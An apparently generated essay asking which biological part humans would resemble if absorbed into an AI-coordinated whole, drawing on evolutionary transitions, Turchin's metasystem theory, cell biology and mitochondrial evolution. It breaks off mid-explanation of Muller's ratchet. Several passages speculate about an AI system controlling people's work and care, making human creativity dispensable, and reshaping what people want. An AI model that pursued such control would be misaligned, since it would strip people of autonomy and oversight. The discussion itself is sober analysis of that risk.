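# Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile workers as analogies for humans under AI

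## How independent units become parts of a larger whole

The cells of a human body descend from single-celled organisms that lived and reproduced on their own. Most types of body cell contain mitochondria, small energy-supplying structures that descend from free-living bacteria. Evolutionary biologists count both changes among the major transitions in the history of life, which produced new levels of organisation or new ways of passing on information. Some writers on evolution expect humans to go through a similar change and become dependent parts of a whole that AI systems coordinate. If they did, which earlier part would they resemble, and would that be bad for them?

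Comparing humans under AI to "parts of a larger whole" means very little until one specifies the kind of part, because the kinds differ a good deal. A body cell lives on what the body supplies and dies when the body's signals trigger its death. A mitochondrion can no longer survive outside the cell. A farmer decides which sheep breed and when they die. Working horses lost most of their jobs once engines could do the same work, and their population then fell by more than half. A worker ant typically spends its life rearing its mother's offspring and has none of its own.

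The scholarly literature on this comparison is young. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a journal issue on whether human society is becoming, or has already become, a higher level of organisation that could dominate the people in it. One contributor, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, proposes that humans and AI could merge into a single evolutionary unit. Another, Daniel McShea, doubts that humans are going through any such transition. Carmel and colleagues describe the field as still largely speculative.

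### Two meanings of "major transition"

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry popularized the term in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which gave it two meanings. One was a change in how living things store and transmit information, such as the switch from RNA to DNA or the origin of human language. The other was a change after which units that could once reproduce independently can reproduce only as part of a larger whole.

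In an essay also titled *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues for limiting Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's definition to events in which independent units become parts of a larger whole. He finds their other criterion, a change in the "way of transmitting information", murky, and he thinks the narrower definition picks out events similar enough that one theory might cover them all. Szathmáry has defended using both criteria because new wholes often need new ways of passing on information. In a body, for instance, dividing liver cells must produce more liver cells, although cells of every other type carry the same genes. The narrower definition matters more for the question about humans. Language, for example, changed how people pass on what they know without stopping anyone from having children.

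Biologists call the narrower kind of event a transition in individuality. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for it. The parts must depend on one another, so that they can replicate only inside the larger unit, and there must be so little conflict among them that a biologist can treat the whole as one organism with one reproductive interest. Some volvocine green algae are a small-scale example. Their colonies contain large cells that reproduce and small cells that beat their whip-like flagella to keep the colony afloat. The ancestors of the small cells lived alone and did both jobs. Today the small cells only swim, and the large cells, which carry the same genes, pass those genes on.

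Mutual dependence and low conflict of interest can occur separately. West and colleagues list *Melipona* bees as a case where colony members depend on each other but still have serious conflicts of interest, and social aphids as a case with little conflict but no mutual dependence. They put humans among the groups that meet neither condition. The bees are the most relevant case for AI because they are evidence that dependence can develop while serious conflicts remain.

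### Selection on wholes and on parts

Natural selection can act on a whole when wholes of that kind vary, the variation affects how much they reproduce, and their offspring resemble them. Bourrat's *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* defines the new individuals that come out of a transition by these three properties. The conditions are abstract enough to hold, in principle, at any level of the biological hierarchy, according to a classical view that Ellen Clarke traces to the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970.

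Suppose that algal colonies differ in their share of swimming cells, that colonies with more swimmers stay nearer the light and leave more daughter colonies, and that daughters inherit their mother's proportions. The share of swimmers will then rise over the generations, even though no swimmer reproduces. If any of these three conditions fails, the process stops. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives a school of fish as an example of a mere aggregation. Schools vary in size and density, but they do not produce daughter schools that resemble them.

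The same conditions can also hold for the parts, whose evolution can then harm the whole. A small cell that stopped swimming and divided instead would leave more descendants inside the colony, but the colony would sink. Colonies can evolve as units only if something prevents this, as the sterility of the small cells does in these algae. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith called the outcome de-Darwinization, meaning that the parts lose some or all of their ability to evolve independently. In *Individuality and selection redux*, Prieto describes the same change as selection shifting to the upper level and being suppressed at the lower one. A human counterpart would be a society in which people's own traits no longer affected how many descendants they left, because the larger system determined the number.

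None of this bears directly on how well the parts live. When West and colleagues write that the interests of the parts have become aligned, they mean reproductive interests. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines two parties as being in conflict only if different values of some trait would maximise the inclusive fitness of each, that is, the success of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In this sense, a body cell that will never leave a descendant outside the body has no conflict with the egg or sperm cells that will. A part can therefore have no conflict with the others even if it never reproduces, and even if it is miserable, provided it is capable of misery. The word "aligned" changes meaning when it is carried over from evolutionary biology to AI.

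### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In 1997 the biologist David Queller divided transitions in individuality into two kinds, which he contrasts in a set of lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. A fraternal transition joins units of the same kind, usually relatives, such as cells in a body or insects in a colony. The units are interchangeable at the start, so the first advantage of joining is scale, as when a clump of cells is harder for a predator to eat than a single cell. Some members then give up reproduction in favour of others. An egalitarian transition joins units of different kinds, as when one microbe began living inside another and the two became the complex cell. Here the first advantage is division of labour, because each partner brings something the other lacks. The transition is called egalitarian because neither partner gives up reproduction in favour of the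 other, though they may still end up unequal in size, power or independence.

Conflict stays low for different reasons in the two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, the main reason is kinship. Biologists measure this as relatedness, or r, the degree to which two individuals share genes by descent beyond the population average. Barring mutations, r equals 1 between the cells of a body that grew from one fertilised egg, so a cell passes on its genes as effectively by helping its neighbour reproduce as by dividing. Partners from different species are not related in this way, and according to Queller's slides, mutual dependence takes the place of kinship.

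West and colleagues describe two mechanisms that can keep partners of different species cooperating. The first is shared fate. Bacteria that pass only from a host to its offspring get more hosts to live in if they help their host breed. The second is a system of rewards and penalties. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that serve them better, and certain squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. Where hosts impose penalties, West and colleagues expect the bacteria to cooperate at a high level even if they are unrelated to each other.

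Humans and AI systems share no genes, so a union between them would have to be egalitarian, without the kinship that limits conflict in bodies and beehives. That leaves the two mechanisms West and colleagues describe, shared fate and the use of rewards and penalties. Neither is obviously comforting if humans are the weaker partner, because shared fate would protect people only as long as the system's success depended on them, and rewards and penalties would protect only people who were useful to it.

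### Metasystem transitions: a definition by control

A separate tradition defines the joining of parts without mentioning natural selection. Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, introduced the metasystem transition in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, he and the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn define it as the creation of a new system, S′, that unites one or more copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. They call S′ a metasystem. The evolution of multicellular organisms is the standard example, but Turchin and Joslyn also count the formation of an army from conscripts and the introduction of Fortran, which placed a translating program above the programs that a computer runs.

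This account depends on what "control" means. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, the controller may change the state of the controlled system in any way, including destroying it, while the controlled system affects the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. Two systems can control each other, but Turchin and his co-editors treat that as a combination of two one-way relations. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, control always changes the components to increase the performance of the entire system, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the components themselves benefit.

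The Principia Cybernetica Project, which produced these pages, was small and short of money. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, Turchin was forced to emigrate from the Soviet Union in 1977 because of his political activity and anti-totalitarian views. Ten years later he made contact with Joslyn, and the two founded the project to build a complete philosophical system collaboratively over computer networks. In 1989 they circulated a founding text by mailing list, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which predicts that some people will join their nervous systems into "super-beings" and holds that such integration can preserve individual freedom. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, became the third editor in 1990, and the project's web server, opened in 1993, was the first in Belgium. In his university profile,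 *Francis Heylighen*, he calls the project "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death. He still holds that humanity is undergoing a metasystem transition towards what he calls a Global Brain.

A farm meets the definition of a metasystem transition but not that of a transition in individuality. *Evolutionary Transitions*, Heylighen's review of several books on the subject, gives a shepherd with a flock as perhaps the simplest illustration of a "manager" who takes control of a group for selfish ends. The shepherd controls where the sheep go and which of them breed, which is enough for a metasystem transition. But shepherd and flock do not reproduce as a unit. The sheep can go to another owner, the shepherd can switch to goats, and no population of shepherd-flock individuals competes and leaves offspring. An AI system that allocated people's work, housing and medical care could stand in the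 same relation to them. It would be a new level of control but not a new evolutionary individual, and if there were only one such system in the world, it could not be a product of selection among rivals. The definition of a transition in individuality includes a near-absence of conflict, but that of a metasystem transition does not, so the harmony of a body does not imply that a managed population will be harmonious.

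Writers in Turchin's tradition do not always distinguish metasystem transitions from major transitions. Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, uses "metasystem" and "major transition" as names for the same thing and counts tribes, kingdoms and nation-states as successive human cases. A kingdom does put people under a new level of control, but its subjects still have their own children, who can move away and serve another king.

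### Mechanisms, not probabilities

Earlier integrations are useful mainly for showing which mechanisms to look for. The example of legumes and their root bacteria is a reason to check whether the stronger partner can tell useful partners from useless ones, and what it withholds from the useless ones. The example of the algae is a reason to check who reproduces and who has stopped. A mechanism that works between a plant and a bacterium may have no counterpart between people and software, and only evidence about people and software can settle whether it does.

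We cannot use these precedents to estimate how likely humans are to become parts of something larger, or to do well out of it. It is not even clear whether life tends towards such transitions. Okasha notes that multicellularity arose at least sixteen times by one estimate, which suggests a tendency. But the great majority of lineages of bacteria and other simple cells never made any transition and have stayed close to their ancient form. The biologist Stephen Stearns has tentatively suggested that humans are "stalled" part-way through a transition. Okasha replies that middling levels of cooperation may be stable, so humans may not be part-way through one at all. He also warns against assuming that all the transitions have the same explanation.

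The sample is also small. Heylighen, criticising attempts to find numerical laws of evolution, points out that most authors distinguish about nine levels of organisation, that nine cases are very few to base a law on, and that the choice of the nine depends partly on who is choosing. His objection applies at least as strongly to a list of how units fared after becoming parts of a larger whole. If someone listed nine precedents and judged that the parts did well in six, that would not mean humans had a two-in-three chance of doing well. Another author could add the horse, drop the lichen, and get a different number.

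## Body cells and the claim that integration preserves freedom

In their 1989 Cybernetic Manifesto, available on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn cited the body's cells as evidence that people could merge into super-beings and remain free. They also predicted a world society and government. Much of their argument is philosophical, but one premise is a factual claim about cells, and biologists know a good deal about whether it is true.

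### The argument of the manifesto

Turchin and Joslyn argue that integration is an evolutionary necessity, because whatever stops developing perishes, and a humanity whose goals ruled out integration would stop developing. They also argue that development now depends on freedom. Evolution used to work by changing genes and testing the bodies they produced, but people vary and select ideas in their heads, which is much faster. A society that suppressed individual creativity, as totalitarian states do, would shut down its source of progress. Humanity therefore needs both integration and freedom, which are in tension.

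The manifesto calls this contradiction "real, but not insoluble", on the grounds that evolution has already solved it at other levels. When cells joined to form multicellular organisms, they kept performing their biological functions, "metabolism and fission" (cell division), and the life of the organism arises through those functions. Turchin and Joslyn regard the creative act of free will as the biological function of a human being. A super-being could therefore depend on the free will of its members, as a body depends on the metabolism and division of its cells.

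The freedom at stake is fairly narrow. The manifesto defines control as a will constraining the freedom of a system, so any super-being that controls its members must take away some of their freedom. It is supposed to leave their ability to create intact. Turchin had made nearly the same argument twelve years earlier in *The Phenomenon of Science*. He expected each stage of social integration to bring some outside restrictions that did not matter for creative work, while freeing the core of the personality. He called totalitarianism a "pseudosolution" that destroys the individual and so loses its source of creativity. He also rejected pure individualism, because he thought it leaves life without any higher meaning and eventually provokes totalitarianism in reaction.

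Turchin and Joslyn set two conditions for a good integration. People must enter freely, so the authors expect only part of humanity, probably a small part, to join. The super-being must also preserve each member's "creative core" and make it immortal, since killing people makes no evolutionary sense once their brains are the source of new ideas. Turchin and Joslyn predict that those who stay out will live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part of humanity, which will ultimately control the universe.

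Some of Turchin's colleagues doubted that a society could become a unit of this kind. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, report an objection from William Powers, the originator of perceptual control theory. On his definition, a control system needs a goal, a sensor, something that compares the two and a means of acting. He argued that society as a whole has no unified goal or common perceptions, so the highest level of control is the individual person. Heylighen and Campbell take a middle position. They think firms and states do constrain people for the group's benefit, but have much fuzzier boundaries than bodies. They ask whether an employee at home watching television is still part of the firm, a question that doesn't arise for a liver cell and its body.

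### Most human cells do not divide

The manifesto is right about metabolism. Every living cell in the body uses energy, including red blood cells, which get it by breaking down sugar. But most human cells do not keep dividing.

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) puts the number of human cells in a 70-kilogram man at about 30 trillion. About 25 trillion of these, or 84%, are red blood cells, an estimate based on 4.9 litres of blood with 5 trillion red blood cells per litre. Mature human red blood cells have no nucleus, so they have no chromosomes to copy and cannot divide. Platelets, which help blood to clot, have no nucleus either. Red blood cells and platelets make up almost 90% of the count, which leaves only about 3 trillion cells with a nucleus.

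A newer count gives a smaller share of cells without a nucleus. In *The human cell count and size distribution*, Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) estimate that a man of the same weight has about 29 trillion cells without a nucleus and 7 trillion with one, so roughly four in five lack a nucleus. Their figures for some white blood cells are several times higher than earlier ones, and they say this difference needs more research.

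The manifesto's premise also fails if cells are measured by mass instead of number, which may be a fairer test because red blood cells are tiny. According to Hatton and colleagues, skeletal muscle cells make up about half of the body's cell mass, and mature muscle cells do not normally divide either. Biologists call such cells terminally differentiated, meaning that they have reached the last stage of specialisation. In many tissues, cells at that stage have permanently stopped dividing.

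Lifting the body's control over a mature muscle cell would not make it able to reproduce. When researchers force such cells to start dividing again, the cells generally die because they begin to copy their DNA and never finish. To find out why, Zribi, Giannitelli and colleagues (2025), in *Structural obstruction to full DNA replication in terminally differentiated skeletal muscle cells*, put nuclei from muscle cells into an extract of frog eggs that supplies all the machinery for copying DNA. Nuclei from immature cells copied all of their DNA, but those from mature cells copied less than half, even after the team had washed out many of their proteins with salt. The obstacle seems to lie in the way mature cells package their DNA.

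This does not hold for every cell. *Restoring the Cell Cycle and Proliferation Competence in Terminally Differentiated Skeletal Muscle* cites evidence that nearly any cell type can at least restart the cell cycle, and argues that biologists should stop calling the non-dividing state irreversible. Biologists long believed that heart muscle cells never divided. These cells do renew themselves, but *Molecular Regulation of Cardiomyocyte Cell Cycle and Regeneration* puts the rate at less than 1% a year by adolescence.

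The free-living ancestors of body cells also faced limits on when they could divide. Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, point out that single-celled organisms also adjust their division to their surroundings and to chemical cues from neighbours, and that some have forms of controlled cell death. In their account, multicellular life changed who benefits from the response. A body cell stops dividing in response to signals from the group, even when stopping puts the cell itself at a disadvantage.

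The body also controls when many of its cells die. Cells in a developing embryo die on signal, and cells with dangerous mutations destroy themselves before they can start a cancer. Many animal cells need constant signals from their neighbours to stay alive. *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2021) describes Ron Sender and Ron Milo's estimate that about 330 billion cells die in an adult human each day and about as many new ones replace them. At that rate, the body makes as many new cells as it contains roughly every 80 days. Many of the dying cells wear out rather than die on signal, but around 90% are blood cells, and their turnover shows how little a body's survival depends on any particular one.

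Most of the 330 billion new cells a day come from dividing precursors in places such as the bone marrow and the gut lining, and most will never divide themselves. A defender of the manifesto could therefore say that fission survives in the body as a whole, but not in the majority of its cells. The high death rate is also hard to reconcile with the promise of immortality, and here the manifesto turns from cells to genes, which it describes as immortal controllers of evolution. It uses cells to argue that people would stay free and genes to argue that they would never die, but no single kind of part in the body supports both claims.

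### Cancer and simpler cells

Cancer cells are the closest thing in a body to cells that have regained their freedom to divide. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, write that multicellular life requires suppressing the fitness of individual cells, and that cancer is a breakdown of this suppression. A mutation that lets a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop gives that cell more descendants than its neighbours. Further mutations can help those descendants avoid controlled death, take more than their share of resources or leave the tissue where they arose. Each mutation can help the cells that carry it spread while harming the body, and the cancer usually dies with the body.

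The problem seems to come with complex bodies in general. Such bodies have evolved independently at least ten times, and Maley and colleagues report cancer, or something like it, in every one of those lineages. They also note that cells that must stay close together cannot "walk away" from a cheater, as people in a society sometimes can. Bodies therefore need ways to detect and remove cheaters on the spot, such as the immune system.

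If a person's creative freedom corresponds to a cell's division, cancer counts against Turchin and Joslyn's claim that bodies preserve this activity. Bodies survive by restricting cell division, and cancer develops when those restrictions fail. A super-being built on the same plan would allow creativity only in approved places and amounts.

Cells in complex bodies have also lost internal parts. In *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, McShea (2002) predicted that as an organism takes over feeding, defence and reproduction from its cells, the cells will lose the structures they once needed for those jobs. He tested this by counting the kinds of parts that biologists had pictured or described inside different cells. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea 2015) reports the averages, excluding a standard set of parts that he assumed nearly every cell has.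 Animal cells averaged 2.77 additional kinds of parts and land plant cells 2.44, compared with 5.54 for free-living single-celled organisms. Choanoflagellates, which are probably close to the ancestors of animals, averaged 4.60.

These counts are rough, because published pictures and descriptions leave out many parts. The comparison with choanoflagellates also depends on what counts as a part. If only free-floating structures count, choanoflagellates are slightly simpler than animal cells. But most of the other comparisons clearly point the same way, and McShea sees the same pattern elsewhere, as in mitochondria, which have fewer genes than their free-living ancestors. He calls the process "machinification", because the parts become less flexible and less able to cope alone. He thinks the most likely cause is selection for economy, but admits there is no positive evidence for this yet. He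 also suggests that the whole is safer when its parts are less able to pursue their own ends.

McShea offers two guesses about how this applies to people, and labels both as unsupported speculation. The first is that life in a complex society may be simplifying people and making them less flexible. The second is that people may have kept abilities that society no longer requires, and that this spare capacity may explain much of their creativity in science and the arts. Turchin would presumably have welcomed the second guess, but it makes creativity a leftover that society has no reason to maintain.

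### A requirement rather than a forecast

Turchin and Joslyn could accept all of this biology and still defend their conclusion. They write "we predict" and "we foresee" when they describe global integration and super-beings, but they use "must" when they discuss freedom. Integration must preserve the creative core, and free will must remain an "inviolable foundation". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a companion page that Heylighen wrote with them in 1993, keeps that wording and calls the synthesis of integration and freedom a challenge that humanity faces. On this reading, the manifesto's claim about freedom is a standard that a good integration would have to meet, and the fact that red blood cells cannot divide does not refute it.

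This is a good reply, and it refutes the charge that Turchin and Joslyn naively expected super-beings to be kind. But the cells were the evidence that a whole can meet the requirement, and they support only a weaker claim. Cells in the gut lining last only a few days, so the body keeps cell division there, but it has almost none in the heart. The body retains a function in a part only to the extent that the whole needs it there, and only for as long. A society in which a few people did all the creative work while everyone else followed instructions would match the body quite well but plainly fail Turchin's requirement.

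The manifesto gives two reasons for protecting creative freedom: it is precious to human beings, and it drives evolution, so a whole that suppresses it will fail. Only the second reason would matter to a super-being that did not care about its members, and it depends on the claim that whatever does not develop perishes. Turchin's own book contains a counterexample, since he describes ant society as absolutely stable and as an evolutionary blind alley, yet ants still exist. A human super-being that reached a similar dead end might also last for a very long time, so the people inside could not count on its collapse to free them.

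Turchin saw this danger and asked whether humanity might fall into the perfectly stable and perfectly happy society that Zamyatin and Huxley described in their novels. He wanted guarantees that no level of control would ever be final, and he advised people to preserve as many alternatives as possible so they could go back if they took a wrong turn. He did not know whether such guarantees were possible, and he even wondered whether human beings might be unsuitable material for integration.

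### Free entry

The condition that people must enter freely has no counterpart in the body, because cells never joined it. The cells of a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, and their kinship is a large part of why bodies work. According to *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, multicellular life in which cells can no longer survive and reproduce alone has evolved only in groups that form by cell division. Turchin and Joslyn therefore use the body as their example but propose that separate individuals join together, which, as far as biologists know, has never produced a body. People who joined by choice would bring separate interests with them. Heylighen and Campbell think human societies are already only weakly integrated for this reason, since the people who cooperate in them also compete with one another.

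It is also unclear how free the choice would be. If outsiders cannot compete with super-beings, people who stay out could lose their livelihoods. Heylighen and Campbell describe a similar problem among trees in a forest. Trees would do better overall if they all stayed short, since growing tall uses resources and exposes them to wind. But a tree that kept to its ideal height would be shaded by its neighbours, so each tree has to compete for height. A person deciding whether to enter a super-being could face the same kind of pressure, even if no one forced the decision.

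How bad this would be depends on whether the two groups need the same things. Turchin and Joslyn chose the comparison with plankton partly because they believed simple organisms still make up most of the living matter on Earth. Most of it is actually land plants, but plankton remain abundant alongside larger organisms. This can happen because, in Heylighen and Campbell's analysis, competition hurts to the extent that the parties share scarce resources. Some changes in one species leave others unaffected or better off, as when lions that hunt more effectively leave more food for vultures. Those who stayed behind might hardly notice if super-beings settled distant stars and left the Earth alone. But if the super-beings wanted the same land and energy, the right to refuse would protect outsiders only if it came with a guaranteed share of both.

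The manifesto calls the whole cosmos a "battlefield", which does not suggest any guarantees for outsiders. The 1993 companion page changes this to "arena for evolution" and drops the sentence saying that outsiders cannot compete. It still says that the integrated part of humanity will control the universe and that super-beings will have advantages for survival. Neither text mentions a right to leave. That omission matters at least as much as the conditions of entry, because someone who has come to depend on a larger system, as a muscle cell depends on a body, may no longer be able to live outside it.

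### Whether human creativity stays necessary

Turchin's practical case for keeping people free depends on their remaining the main source of creativity. He expected machines to take over any work that people could reduce to rules. An early example was scanning photographs for the tracks of subatomic particles, and he thought machines would later design experiments under general scientific guidance. People would move on to whatever work was still creative, and the boundary between creative and uncreative work would keep moving upward. Turchin defined creativity as going beyond an existing system of control, and he placed the work of computers inside such systems. He never discusses what would happen to people if machines did creative work too.

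An AI system that devises new concepts and methods does what he reserved for human beings. In the manifesto's terms, it would be a second engine of evolution, and a whole that included it would need human free will only where people added something that the AI could not supply as well or with as few resources. Body cells lost structures as the whole took over their functions, and people's creative freedom could lose its protection in a similar way, without anyone being hostile to it. The companion page comes close to describing this possibility. Its super-beings are hybrids of brains and computers that would survive the death of any one biological component. That sounds like immortality to someone who identifies with the system, but it also means that the people who are its components are replaceable.

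The comparison with cells leaves out how it would feel to be such a part, which is what most people would care about. Cells have no interests that we know of. A red blood cell is presumably no worse off for having lost its nucleus, so neither the success of bodies nor the daily death of billions of cells is evidence of how well the parts fare. People do have interests and can object when somebody overrides them, but they might stop objecting. Turchin worried that a detailed understanding of the brain would allow the manipulation of human desires, and he asked what our descendants would "want to want". If the members of a super-being said they were content and felt free, that alone would not show whether it had preserved their freedom or changed what they wanted.

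## Mitochondria: how a free-living bacterium became part of the cell

Mitochondria produce most of the chemical fuel, ATP, that human cells run on. Their bacterial ancestor merged with its host roughly two billion years ago, in the classic example of an egalitarian transition. Ultraphyte's 2013 blog post *Mitochondrial Singularity* suggested that we are becoming the mitochondria of our machines.

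In humans, the remaining bacterial genome is a ring of DNA 16,569 base pairs long, with 37 genes. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that help build those proteins. But a mitochondrion uses more than 1,000 different proteins, and according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*, its own DNA encodes only about 1% of them. Genes in the cell's nucleus encode the rest. *MitoCOGs* puts the total for mammals at 1,500 or more, which would make the share encoded by mitochondrial DNA even smaller.

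### From partner to organelle

The host was probably an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Its closest known living relatives are the Asgard archaea. The bacterium was an alphaproteobacterium or a close relative of that group. Together, the host and the bacterium gave rise to the eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, which include all animals, plants and fungi and many single-celled species.

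The archaeon and the bacterium may have begun by exchanging products. Under the hydrogen hypothesis, one of the models in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, the archaeon depended on hydrogen, which the bacterium gave off as waste. Biologists call this kind of feeding relationship syntrophy. The idea gained some support in 2020, when *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface* described a laboratory-grown Asgard archaeon that lives by syntrophy. The researchers call their own account of the merger hypothetical, since about two billion years separate this archaeon from the ancient host.

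A bacterium inside another cell can do without many of the genes it needed outside. If the host already supplies a nutrient, a mutation that breaks the bacterium's gene for making it does no harm, so natural selection no longer removes such mutations. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) attributes the rapid early loss of many genes to this overlap with the host's genome. Losing an unneeded gene can even help, because a cell contains many copies of the mitochondrial genome and maintaining them takes energy.

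Other genes moved to the nucleus. Pieces of mitochondrial DNA still end up there fairly often, in humans on a timescale of generations. But a stray piece does nothing useful until the cell can read it and deliver its product to the mitochondrion. The new copy needs control sequences that work in the nucleus, and in many species its sequence must also change because mitochondria read parts of the genetic code differently. If all this happens, the cell has two working copies of the gene for a while. A mutation can then destroy the copy in the mitochondrion without harming the cell, and after that the mitochondrion depends on the nucleus for that protein.

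The cell builds these proteins outside the mitochondrion. Many of them carry a short sequence at one end that works like an address label, and channels in the mitochondrial membranes pull the labelled proteins inside. Many of the imported proteins come from genes that were not inherited from the bacterium. *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA* reports an estimate that 800 human genes descend from alphaproteobacteria, of which only about 200 serve the mitochondrion. The proteins made from the others now work elsewhere in the cell.

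The host's genes also came to control how mitochondria divide and when the cell destroys them. In animal cells, a nuclear gene encodes Drp1, a protein that forms a ring around a mitochondrion and squeezes it in two. Another nuclear gene encodes PINK1, which helps the cell dispose of faulty mitochondria. A healthy mitochondrion imports PINK1 and breaks it down, but a badly damaged one cannot import it properly. PINK1 then builds up on the surface and activates another protein, Parkin, which marks the mitochondrion for digestion. The thirteen proteins that human mitochondria still encode are all parts of the machinery for producing ATP, so none of them gives the mitochondrion this kind of control over its division or survival.

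### Which steps came first

No known living organism represents an intermediate stage of this merger, so the order of events is hard to establish. The main dispute is over whether the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived. In "mitochondria-early" accounts, such as the hydrogen hypothesis, the partnership came first and supplied the energy for a large, complex cell. In "mitochondria-late" accounts, the host had already evolved most features of complex cells.

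In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) tested these accounts by dating gene duplications. When a gene duplicates, one copy can take on a new function, which can be no older than the duplication. The team estimated dates for 135 gene families from differences between their sequences, using fossils to calibrate the rate of change. They conclude that the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and that 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin had happened before then. If so, the host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus. The dates do not settle whether the host could already engulf other cells, which is one way the bacterium could have got in.

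*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* is more favourable to the idea that mitochondria triggered the complexity. It points out that biologists once expected to find eukaryotes whose ancestors never had mitochondria, but have found none. This fits both accounts, though. Kay and colleagues estimate that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes existed 1.8 to 1.67 billion years ago, so hosts without mitochondria had hundreds of millions of years to die out. The gene duplications are more direct evidence, and they favour a late arrival. The dates are less secure. Earlier studies put the split between the mitochondrial lineage and its bacterial relatives anywhere from 2.7 to 0.91 billion years ago, and discovering a closer relative of either partner would change the estimates again.

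The order of gene transfer and protein import is also uncertain. Some form of import must have existed before mitochondria lost any gene whose protein they still needed, because otherwise a copy in the nucleus could not have supplied that protein. Kay and colleagues date several duplications in the import machinery to within about 200 million years of the start of the partnership, which suggests that import developed early. But these dates too are maximum ages, so the duplications could have happened later.

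### Most mitochondria kept a remnant

Most mitochondria have lost nearly all of their original genome but kept a small part. According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024), over 99% of the ancestral genes moved to the nucleus or disappeared, but the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes still encoded at least 69 proteins. Of these genes, the single-celled organism *Andalucia godoyi* has kept about 67, while *Chromera velia*, which lives inside corals, has kept two. Most of the losses seem to have come in bursts, with relatively few changes over the last billion years.

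Butenko and colleagues know of no oxygen-breathing eukaryote without a mitochondrial genome, and they think the one reported exception is probably an error. Some eukaryotes that live with little or no oxygen have lost the genome completely. Some parasites, such as *Giardia*, have only mitosomes, tiny organelles related to mitochondria that contain no DNA and do not produce ATP. Hydrogenosomes, which are also related to mitochondria, make ATP without oxygen and release hydrogen. They have lost their DNA in most species, but those of *Nyctotherus ovalis*, which lives in cockroach guts, have kept some.

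*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism isolated from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. In most eukaryotes that live without oxygen, a remnant of the mitochondrion still helps to assemble iron-sulfur clusters, small structures that many enzymes need. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for assembling these clusters elsewhere in the cell. After that, nothing essential depended on the organelle, and the lineage lost it even though it had been part of the cell for a very long time.

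### Why some genes stay

Nuclear genes supply 99% of a mitochondrion's proteins. The other 1%, which mitochondria still encode, tend to be strongly hydrophobic, meaning that they repel water. One hypothesis is that their genes stayed in the mitochondrion because, if the cell made such proteins elsewhere, they would be hard to pull through the mitochondrion's membranes, or the cell might send them to the wrong compartment.

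Another hypothesis is that each mitochondrion needs local control over its energy production. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* illustrates this with a plant cell that contains about 100 plastids, the organelles that carry out photosynthesis. Suppose one plastid needs more of one component to keep its chemical reactions in balance. If the gene for that component were in the nucleus, the cell would have to make more for all 100 plastids. A gene inside the plastid can respond to conditions there. The same reasoning applies to mitochondria, where an imbalance in these reactions produces chemicals that can damage the organelle and eventually kill the cell.

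Veeraragavan and colleagues describe how their group tested these explanations statistically on thousands of mitochondrial genomes. Hydrophobicity helped predict which genes stay, as did a protein's position within the larger structure it belongs to. Genes for the most central proteins were the most likely to have stayed in the mitochondrion. This fits the local-control hypothesis, since the central proteins govern how the structure is assembled. The gene's chemical make-up also mattered, though the group can only guess why. In another comparison, species with varied and demanding surroundings, such as organisms fixed in one place, had kept more genes in their mitochondria than parasites that live inside a host.

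Butenko and colleagues think that both hypotheses are partly right but leave much of the variety between species unexplained. They argue that chance played a large part, because a newly transferred gene usually works slightly worse than the original. The transfer can therefore become permanent only in small populations, where chance can outweigh selection, and only when mitochondrial genes mutate quickly. They accept that transfer saves energy, because a cell has many mitochondrial genomes and usually only one nucleus. But they doubt that nuclear control brought any immediate advantage, which would mean that most of the genes moved for some other reason.

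### Why the losses are hard to reverse

Small asexual populations tend to accumulate harmful mutations by a process called Muller's ratchet. Suppose only five of a population's 100 genomes are free of harmful mutations, and by chance none of those five is copied. The best remaining genomes now have one harmful mutation each. In a sexual population, two damaged genomes can combine their undamaged parts to restore a clean one. Without such mixing, a clean genome can return only if a new mutation exactly reverses the earlier one, which is very rare. Eventually the genomes with one harmful mutation are also lost by chance, and the best that remain have two.

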